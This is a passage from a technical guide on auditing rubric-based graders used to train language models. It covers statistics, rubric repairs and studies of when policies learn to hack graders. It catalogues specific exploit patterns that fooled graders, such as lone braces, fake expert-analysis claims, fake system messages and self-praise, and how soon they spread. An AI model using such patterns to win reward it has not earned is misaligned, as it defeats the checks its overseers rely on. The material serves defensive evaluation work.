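| Complete passes | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Judged by detection rate, the useless grader in the first column is the best of the three.

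A milder version of this problem appears in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training. The researchers tried adding a criterion to their medical rubrics that asked whether an answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. The grader marked it unmet on 54.0% of unaltered answers, 56.3% of harmless paraphrases and 80.5% of answers that contained a planted, mildly inappropriate recommendation. The planted recommendation raised the rate by only about 26 percentage points over the unaltered answers. Deleting an answer's key sentence, a serious flaw, raised it to just 57.1%, hardly more than paraphrasing did.

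### How much a count can prove

Suppose a grader misses 45 of 250 flawed variants, or 18%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, and a 95% interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for yes-or-no results:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of results)

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, here from 13.2% to 22.8%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts and rates near 0% or 100%, runs from 13.7% to 23.2%.

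The simple formula fails when the grader misses nothing, because the standard error is then zero. A direct calculation is better. If the true miss rate were 1.2%, the chance of seeing no misses in 250 variants would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. So a perfect result still allows a true miss rate of up to about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of variants gives nearly the same answer and is easy to remember.

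When two graders mark the same variants, the tester should compare them variant by variant. Suppose one grader misses 45 of 250 and the other misses 30, a difference of 6 percentage points. Treating the two results as unrelated gives an interval from −0.2 to 12.2 points, so the graders could be equally good. But if both graders miss the same 25 variants, the first alone misses another 20 and the second alone misses another 5. Miller's formula for paired results then narrows the interval to between 2.2 and 9.8 points, which favours the second grader.

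A developer who compares graders on a dozen flaw families may find some differences by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes two corrections for this. Holm's method, the stricter one, compares the smallest of 12 p-values with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next with 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. Both are useful before claiming that a repair worked.

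### Variants of one answer are not independent

These intervals assume that each variant comes from a different base answer. If the 250 variants come from 25 base answers, ten from each, they contain less information. For example, the grader may misjudge all ten variants of a base answer because its lattice explanation is unusually worded.

In the worst case, the 45 misses include every variant of four base answers and half the variants of a fifth. The remedy is to resample whole base answers:

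1. Draw 25 base answers at random from the original 25, allowing repeats.
2. Take all ten variants of each one drawn and calculate the miss rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and drop the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

The remaining results run from about 4% to 34%, compared with 13.7% to 23.2% when the variants counted as independent. Resampling can't show the uncertainty in a perfect result, because every draw also contains no misses. It is then safest to count base answers instead of variants. No misses on 25 base answers is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 11%.

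Corrections of this size also occur in practice. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test and nearly doubled it on a maths test that asks each question in several languages. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed a weak set of tests during training and found that 47.57% were wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give an interval of about 46%–49%, but resampling by task widened it to 36.4%–60.5%.

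Repeated gradings of one variant are related too, so the tester should average them before calculating an interval. Repeats improve precision less than new answers do. In one of Miller's examples, scoring each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If the budget allows 240 gradings, grading 120 variants twice each will usually give a more precise average than grading 12 variants 20 times each.

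### One open family can ruin a good average

A grader that catches every flaw in 11 of 12 equally large families and none in the twelfth has an average detection rate of 92%, but the policy can exploit it using the twelfth family alone. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

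Two of the experiments they describe show how large the difference can be. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In the other, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The second model could earn a reward every time by writing that word, whereas the first had no such habit to learn.

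### Setting a threshold

There is no agreed standard for how many flaws a rubric grader may miss before it is unfit for training. The closest thing to a theoretical minimum comes from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses training with an unreliable checker using Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

In this analysis, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. A grader that credits 40% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has a J of 0.3, so the policy should still learn, but more slowly.

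That bar is far too low for approving a grader. One of the models in Gupta and Joshi's survey collapsed with 30% of its rewards reversed, a J of 0.4. The index also averages over all wrong answers, so it can be high even when the grader accepts every answer with one kind of flaw. Calculating J separately for each family of flaws is more informative. If the grader credits every answer in a family, the false positive rate there is 100% and J can't be above zero.

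Developers therefore have to set their own limits, and three considerations should influence them.

To judge how harmful a flaw is, it helps to imagine a policy that makes the mistake in every answer, since training may produce one. A policy that always reverses the lattice explanation teaches people something false, which is worse than giving less complete answers by never mentioning 4 °C.

If the policy already produces a flaw often, that flaw needs a stricter limit than an equally harmful one that the policy rarely produces, because training can reinforce it from the first step.

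*Rejecting correct answers.* A stricter grader usually rejects more correct answers, often on hard questions, which have few correct answers to learn from. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. False positives still seem somewhat worse than false negatives. In coding experiments, the policy scored 20.8 without grader errors. With J fixed at 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

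The limit should apply to the highest rate consistent with the test results, not the observed rate. This also sets the minimum test size. Showing that a grader misses fewer than 5% of reversed explanations takes about 60 base answers with no misses, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300.

Neutral variants also need a limit on how much the score may change. A test on five answers would rarely find a significant difference between prose and bulleted versions, so finding none proves little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance the largest difference that still counts as no change. For the ice rubric, a tester might choose half a point out of 15 and accept the grader only if the whole confidence interval for the average change lies within half a point of zero.

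### Rewording and splitting criteria

Changes to the rubric are the easiest repairs to inspect and undo. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes seven kinds of edit for a criterion that a model can exploit. The examples apply them to the ice question.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Say when the criterion applies | "Apply this only if the answer explains why ice floats" |
| Say what earns no credit | "Naming hydrogen bonds without their effect earns nothing" |
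| Cap the score | "An answer without a cause earns at most 2 of the 4 points" |
| Split the criterion | Separate criteria for lower density and the 9% figure |
| Replace a vague quality with something observable | "States that the lattice is open" instead of "explains the structure well" |
| Add an example of an answer that shouldn't pass | "Hydrogen bonds are important to the structure of ice" |
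| Forbid compensation | "Extra facts can't make up for a missing cause" |

Roy and colleagues tested the edits on rubrics that apply to many questions. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose, a second scored them, and a third decided whether the high-scoring ones were exploits. The team kept an edit only if it lowered the exploit rate on separate development data without making judges agree less. The rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement between judges, fell from 0.531 to 0.519 in the final audit. Without the condition on agreement, the exploit rate fell further, to 29.9%, but α dropped to 0.488.

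Rewording helped, but more than a third of the attacks still worked. The rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model identified. A stronger attacker might also find exploits that this one missed.

A developer who rewords a criterion to close a loophole can also easily overcorrect, accidentally requiring an exact phrase, order or length that the task doesn't need. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) adds such requirements on purpose, as one of the operators it uses to damage sound rubrics. It also keeps the total weight constant when it merges or duplicates criteria. This rule is useful for repairs too, because it stops a split criterion from gaining influence over the others.

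### Making essential criteria a gate: ProRubric

A rubric's total score can be misleading even when every criterion is sound. Under the usual formula, an answer can miss the one thing that matters and make up the points with several easy facts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, examines this problem and proposes a repair called ProRubric.

Once, before training, a language model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group, and it loses them if the failure clause applies.

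In the ice rubric, the criteria for density, the lattice and not blaming trapped air could form one group worth 13 points, and the 4 °C fact could be separate.

| Answer | Ordinary sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| 4 °C sentence missing | 13/15 | 13/15 |
| Lattice explanation reversed | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| 9% figure missing | 10/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty answer | 4/15 | 0/15 |

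Grouping removes the points an empty answer would otherwise get, and it changes how much the policy gains by learning one fact. If criteria are independent, the gain is the group's share of the weight multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the group's other criteria. Suppose the policy never blames trapped air and states the density facts half the time. Learning the lattice explanation then adds 0.43 (13/15 × 0.5) to the expected reward, compared with 0.27 (4/15) under the ordinary sum. If the policy states the density facts only one time in ten, the gain with grouping falls to 0.09.

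The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with both kinds of reward. They measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on physicians' criteria held out of training).

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
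| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In response to "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the ordinary sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model wrote 5,300 and met both. In medicine, grouping alone produced most of the improvement and shortening the answers produced almost none, so the sum itself seems to have been a large part of the problem. In science, grouping the original criteria alone or rewriting them one by one alone recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which does both.

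ProRubric is only a partial repair, because the trained model remained well below the untrained one on appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so adding material still raises the score. Two simpler changes are also worth trying. Having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric in medicine, with an appropriateness of 36.7. Adding the criterion about scope and suitability raised appropriateness to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and to 43.1 with ProRubric, even though the grader applied that criterion erratically. A criterion that does poorly in a stress test may therefore still be useful in training.

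The researchers also ran a stress test before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Ordinary sum | Grouped but not rewritten | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
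| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The ordinary sum gave points for name-dropping and barely changed when an answer included a dangerous recommendation. ProRubric penalised the recommendation, but deleting the most important advice still lowered its score by only 2.2 points.

With gates, an answer loses more points to a false negative. If the grader wrongly refuses each of the three criteria in the 13-point group 5% of the time, an answer that meets all three loses all 13 points in about 14% of gradings. Large groups can also give every answer in a set the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. When the researchers put a whole rubric into one group, this happened in about two-thirds of the sets sampled in training. A developer should therefore measure false negatives first and gate only criteria that an answer must meet to succeed.

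### Moving facts to code or changing the grader

If the grader keeps misreading an exact value after the criterion is clear, a program can make the comparison instead, as in Yu and colleagues' audit. New code needs testing just as a new criterion does. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote extra tests to repair weak coding benchmarks, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

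If failures continue across several clearly worded criteria, the developer can next try a different grader. The developer then has to rerun the whole suite, since the new model may have weaknesses the old one lacked. Combining several graders helps less than one would expect from their number. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier models acting as judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

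### Training the grader on altered answers: CROME

A developer with access to the grader's weights can also train it on flawed and neutral variants. The best-known example is CROME, which Srivastava and colleagues published in June 2025. CROME trains a reward model, but the method could also work for a rubric grader.

In CROME, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. This produces pairs with a known winner. For neutral pairs, CROME takes two existing answers and matches both with the same unrelated question. Both are now equally irrelevant, so the reward model should score them the same, whatever their length or style. This avoids the risk that a paraphrase changes the meaning. For a rubric grader, the equivalent would be to submit a good and a bad explanation of photosynthesis as answers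 to the ice question, and both should score 4/15.

Training uses a different loss for each kind of pair, where d is the first answer's score minus the second's and σ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1:

loss when the first answer is better = −log σ(d)

loss for a tie = −½ × (log σ(d) + log σ(−d))

If the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second, the loss is 0.13 when the first is better and 1.13 when the two should tie. The tie loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. The team kept only the altered pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or had low confidence.

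The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

CROME was also more accurate on 21 of 23 reWordBench transformations, none of which it had seen in training. This is good evidence that it learned more than the particular edits it was trained on. But most of its advantage came from higher overall accuracy, since its relative drop under the transformations was 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, CROME scored 61.7% on Chat Hard, below RRM's 64.8%.

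Every version trained with neutral pairs was more robust than one trained only on better and worse answers. This fits the earlier warning about detection, since a grader that learns only from flaws may learn to penalize edits in general.

### How repair overfits the tests

Any repair can overfit the examples that led to it, as may have happened with Wahi's code judge. A grader whose prompt lists "complete and definitive" as empty praise will pass the test that contains those words but may still reward "thorough and conclusive".

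To find out, the tester reserves some operators and some base answers before starting any repairs. Mubric's 201 operators are convenient for this because Yang and colleagues built them for use on any task, and a tester might set 40 of them aside. Reserving whole operators is best because two variants made by the same operator are often nearly alike. After the repair, the tester compares four detection rates, shown here with invented results.

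| | Base answers used in repair | Fresh base answers |
|---|---|---|
| Operators used in repair | 96% | 94% |
| Reserved operators | 71% | 69% |

This grader handles fresh answers well but misses unfamiliar flaws, so the repair probably taught it to recognize only the operators used in the repair. If the lower rates were in the right-hand column instead, the developer would suspect that the prompt relied on details of the original answers. The reserved operators may also be harder to detect, so the tester needs the grader's results on them from before the repair.

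A reserved operator is useful for only one check, because once the developer changes the grader in response to it, it becomes one of the operators used in repair. The next check needs a new reserved operator.

### A record for the ice grader

In this invented record, the tester collects 60 correct answers that the policy gave to the ice question, confirms that each deserves 15/15, and applies each operator once to every answer. The grader makes an error when it gives a flawed variant points it should have lost, or takes points from a neutral one. The error rate limit is 5% for false explanations and empty answers, and 10% for everything else.

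| Test | Errors in 60 | Highest likely rate | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice explanation reversed | 0 | 4.9% | 5% | Pass |
| Text replaced with an opening brace | 0 | 4.9% | 5% | Pass |
| 9% figure deleted | 21 | 46% | 10% | Repair |
| Lattice deleted, density facts repeated | 1 | 7.7% | 10% | Pass |
| Lattice deleted, invented article cited | 4 | 15% | 10% | Test more |
| "Ice sinks in seawater" added | 60 | 100% | 5% | Repair |
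| Neutral: bulleted list | 1 | 7.7% | 10% | Pass |

The grader detects 91% of the flaws, excluding the seawater row, which exposes a gap in the rubric. It still misses a third of the deleted figures. Its error rate on invented articles is below the limit, but 60 answers are too few to be sure. The tester grades another 120 and finds four more errors. With eight errors in 180 answers, the highest likely error rate is 7.9%, so the grader passes.

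The developer splits the density criterion into two and adds a negative criterion for the seawater claim. The tester then repeats the tests with new answers and reserved operators.

| Repair | Test | Errors in 60 | Highest likely rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density criterion split | 9% figure deleted | 1 | 7.7% | Pass |
| Density criterion split | Reserved: "noticeably more volume" instead of the figure | 14 | 34% | Repair again |
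| Program checks the figure | "Noticeably more volume" | 0 | 4.9% | Pass |
| Program checks the figure | Neutral: "one-eleventh more volume" | 5 | 17% | Repair again |
| Program also reads fractions | "One-eleventh more volume" | 0 | 4.9% | Pass |
| Seawater criterion added | "Ice sinks in seawater" | 0 | 4.9% | Pass |
| Seawater criterion added | Reserved: "half of an iceberg is above the surface" | 60 | 100% | Open |

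After these repairs, the tester reruns the first table's tests because the rubric and the grading code have both changed. The iceberg row remains unresolved because the new criterion covers only seawater. The general criterion against false claims would cover it but is harder to apply, so the developer decides to train with the narrow one. The developer records the gap and arranges for someone to read a sample of the policy's answers every 50 steps to check for other false claims.

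## How well the tests predict exploits found in training

The developer used the ice grader in training after it had passed a list of tests, with one known gap remaining. That decision is sound only if results on planted flaws predict what a policy does later. A developer may want to predict which of two graders will do more damage, which flaw the policy will exploit, or when it will start, and a measure that predicts one of these can fail to predict another.

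### What benchmark accuracy predicts

The older evidence comes from reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies with reward models of different accuracy. The more accurate ones tended to produce better policies, but the correlation was weak, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

Scores on RewardBench 2 (June 2025) correlate more closely with how well a reward model picks the best of several answers (best-of-N selection) than with the results of policy training. One likely reason is that best-of-N selection uses a fixed policy, whereas training shifts the policy towards answers the reward model overrates.

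*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why even an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly. Accuracy measures how often a reward model puts two answers in the right order, not how far apart it scores them. If all of a policy's answers receive nearly the same reward, training is slow however good the ranking is. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores further apart can train the policy faster. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one policy and not another.

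The extreme case is a low-signal rubric, such as one that checks only whether the answer says that ice floats. Even with a perfect grader, nearly every answer would score 1/1, so the policy would learn almost nothing. Because GRPO amplifies small score differences, exact ties are probably a bigger problem for rubric graders than small gaps.

### Which grader fares worse

For rubric graders, error rates measured before training did predict which grader would cause more trouble. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders on the untrained policy's answers, then trained policies with a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they graded new answers to 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the grader had not credited at the previous check but credited now. They then calculated an exploitation rate:

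exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

Counting only new credits separates what the policy is learning from what it could already do. The rate is a low estimate because a credit counts only if all three panel models reject it.

| Grader and subject | False positives before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
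| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |

The four runs rank in the same order in both columns, but the false positive rate did not predict how much exploitation would grow. With GPT-4o-mini, exploitation grew by 26 percentage points in medicine but only 12 in science, where the grader had started with almost twice as many false positives. Four runs are also a small sample, and the team could afford only one of each kind.

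HealthBench provided an independent check on the medical policies. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising throughout, so the decline in its policy was not visible in the reward.

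The kinds of error were also predictable. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into the six patterns behind the criterion-level operators. Each pattern's share barely changed during training and was similar for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits. This supports testing for those six weaknesses before training. But the categories are broad, and the team derived them from the same wrong credits, so a new exploit could easily fit into an existing category.

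Testing the grader alone could not have predicted the damage that came from the rubrics, so tests for flaws outside the rubric are a better warning here. A stronger grader reduced the loss of overall quality, measured on a 7-point scale, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model in all four runs, and the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons even in the science run with the stronger grader.

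*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared more graders on a simpler task. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths with eight graders, in 12 combinations. Each grader was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct.

Before training, Wang measured each grader's AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. During training, Wang measured how far the grader had moved towards accepting every wrong answer:

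fooled fraction = (false positive rate now − rate at the start) ÷ (1 − rate at the start)

For example, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 47% after 100 steps, which gives (0.47 − 0.16) ÷ 0.84, or 0.37. The table shows the seven graders used to train the smaller policy.

| Grader | AUC before training | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Step at which it reached 0.3 |
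|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 19 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 14 |

Graders with a higher AUC generally had a lower fooled fraction. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 over all 12 combinations, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. But Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same AUC and ended with fooled fractions 0.15 apart. Model size was useful for predicting the fooled fraction within a model family but a poor predictor across families.

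The policies learned to write fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one in which every step is right until the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 0.04. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 0.054 and the smaller one showed no clear gain, so only the larger policy's lack of progress can be attributed to the graders.

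Wang then tested eight candidates for a better predictor than AUC. The one Wang selected had a correlation of 0.95 with the fooled fraction on the first eight combinations, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang froze the prediction formula and tried it on three new graders. The new measure ranked two of the three pairs correctly, and AUC ranked all three pairs correctly. A random ranking of three graders would be correct one time in six, so the test doesn't prove that AUC is better, but the new measure's apparent advantage disappeared. A developer who searches old training runs for the best-fitting audit score should expect its advantage to disappear on new graders too.

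Wang limits the result to general-purpose models prompted to grade. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a fine-tuned grader was more accurate than the model it came from but was exploited more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, in all three runs and the original model in only one of three. The fine-tuned grader also accepted answers with no content more often, so for these two graders that test predicted exploitation and accuracy did not.

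### Which flaw the policy finds

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the grader sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure they call *exposure*:

exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that use a pattern, such as a lone opening brace. The false positive rate is the share of problems on which the grader accepts that pattern as a correct answer. In these experiments, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. One pattern appeared in 2.13% of them and the grader accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewarded exploits per step.

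The team worked out exposure before each run:

1. They listed 14 known patterns, including lone symbols, gibberish, openings such as "Thought process:" and claims that an expert analysis had confirmed the answer.
2. They submitted each pattern to the grader as the answer to 471 maths problems and counted how often it was accepted.
3. They sampled about 4,000 answers from the starting policy and counted each pattern.
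4. They multiplied the results and recorded the ranking.

The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few to study. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with answers that used the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages among the patterns between runs. A pattern that often fooled the grader could therefore be rare in one run and common in another.

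The 24 core runs paired four graders with hard and easy problems three times each. Another nine runs used three other graders on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. The 33 planted runs had 14 patterns each, which gave 462 chances for exploitation. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that used it and passed the grader rose by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

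The policy began exploiting the grader in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern that the policy exploited first. The last column gives the AUC, which here is the chance that an exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one.

| Measure | First exploit named correctly | AUC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
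| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

Each grader has a single accuracy figure for all patterns, so accuracy can't predict which pattern will be exploited. The false positive rate alone separated dangerous patterns from harmless ones fairly well. Exposure was most useful for predicting which dangerous pattern would come first. In five of the 12 runs, the pattern that came first had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest propensity.

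Four of the five planned main tests gave significant results. Exposure outperformed each of the three other measures, and these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Hard problems also led to significantly more exploitation than easy ones. The effect of the planted dose fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), so the evidence that raising propensity causes exploitation is weaker than the other results suggest.

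Exposure has a blind spot for difficulty. On hard problems, exploitation began at exposures as low as 1.92, while on easy problems patterns with exposures up to 9.4 never spread. An exploit gains ground only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, and on easy problems most of those answers are right. Lyu and colleagues therefore tested a second score, which subtracts the grader's average acceptance rate, q, from the false positive rate:

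expected advantage = propensity × (false positive rate − q) ÷ √(q × (1 − q))

This raised the AUC in the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993.

### Predictions fixed before training

A measure can fit past runs but fail on new ones, as Wang's did. Lyu and colleagues recorded further predictions before starting ten additional runs.

Six of these runs began with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The team chose each pair so that exposure would disagree with either the false positive rate or propensity. The table shows one run for each pair.

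| Grader | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of expert analysis | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| | "Correct", with a promise of proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Correct", with a promise of proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
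| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Ranking the patterns by exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. Ranking them by false positive rate would have predicted the wrong one in four runs, and ranking them by propensity would have done so in the other two.

In the remaining four runs, the researchers simulated a repair by repeating earlier runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of these runs, and the false positive rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, the policy exploited the same pattern as before. When the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before, the policy moved on to another, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later. Repairing the weakness with the highest false positive rate may therefore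 have no effect, and repairing the most exposed weakness may delay exploitation only briefly unless the next most exposed ones are repaired too.

The false positive rate is still useful for anticipating later exploits, which exposure doesn't predict. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had taken over from the first exploit by step 300, and each time it had the higher false positive rate. Once the first exploit fills most of a group of answers, only a pattern that the grader accepts even more often can stand out.

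One validity check shows how much a policy's propensity to produce exploits matters. The team trained the policy without any planted patterns against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the vulnerable grader that served as a positive control. Only five of the policy's 76,800 answers matched a known pattern, and no exploit developed. The grader is still exploitable, since Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit it after about 450 steps. This run ended at 300 steps and used a different policy and different problems, so it is unclear whether longer training would have been enough for an exploit to develop.

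New models still need this audit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems but hardly any other pattern. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

### When exploitation starts

In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern took off after the grader had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times. A pattern with a higher exposure collects these rewards sooner, and the team fitted a simple formula to the results:

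starting step ≈ 281 ÷ exposure^1.03

For an exposure of 3.33, the formula predicts that exploitation will start at step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. It started at step 60. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation started within the predicted range but early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. A developer could use such a formula to decide how often to inspect the policy's answers, but would have to get the constant from runs with a similar set-up.

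A grader's accuracy is a poor predictor of when exploitation starts in training. In Wang's experiments, the correlation between AUC and the starting step was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. Of the seven graders in the table, only Qwen2.5-7B went much longer than the rest before exploitation started.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies when exploitation starts in CHERRL, a test environment with planted biases that add 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score of answers with a chosen habit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four such habits on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. They knew the score without the bonus, so they could track the gap between the two scores. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where this gap and the habit's share of high-scoring answers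 had both passed a threshold.

From the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the habit in successful answers ÷ odds of the habit in unsuccessful answers

Suppose 10% of successful answers and 18% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 10 to 90 and 18 to 82, so the odds ratio is about 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so 0.5 means self-praise is associated with failure.

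| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Exploitation started |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or polite closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

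Within each dataset, exploits with lower odds ratios started later. The researchers suggest that ordinary training reinforces a habit that often accompanies success, so the policy uses it more and soon finds the bonus. However, self-praise had both of the very low ratios and both of the very late starts, and it could have started late for another reason, such as being rare at first.

The researchers also use rarity to explain why no exploitation appeared in two settings, the warm closing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results on propensity. The odds ratio doesn't measure rarity, because a habit found in 1% of both good and bad answers has the same ratio as one found in 50% of both.

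Exploitation also started sooner when the undeserved reward was larger. For "feel free" on HealthBench, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. An undeserved 5-point credit is therefore likely to spread sooner than a 2-point one in groups of varied answers.

Self-praise was the last exploit to start on both datasets, and it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without any bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. A trial run that ended at step 300 would have shown no sign of the exploit.

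### When a predicted exploit does little harm

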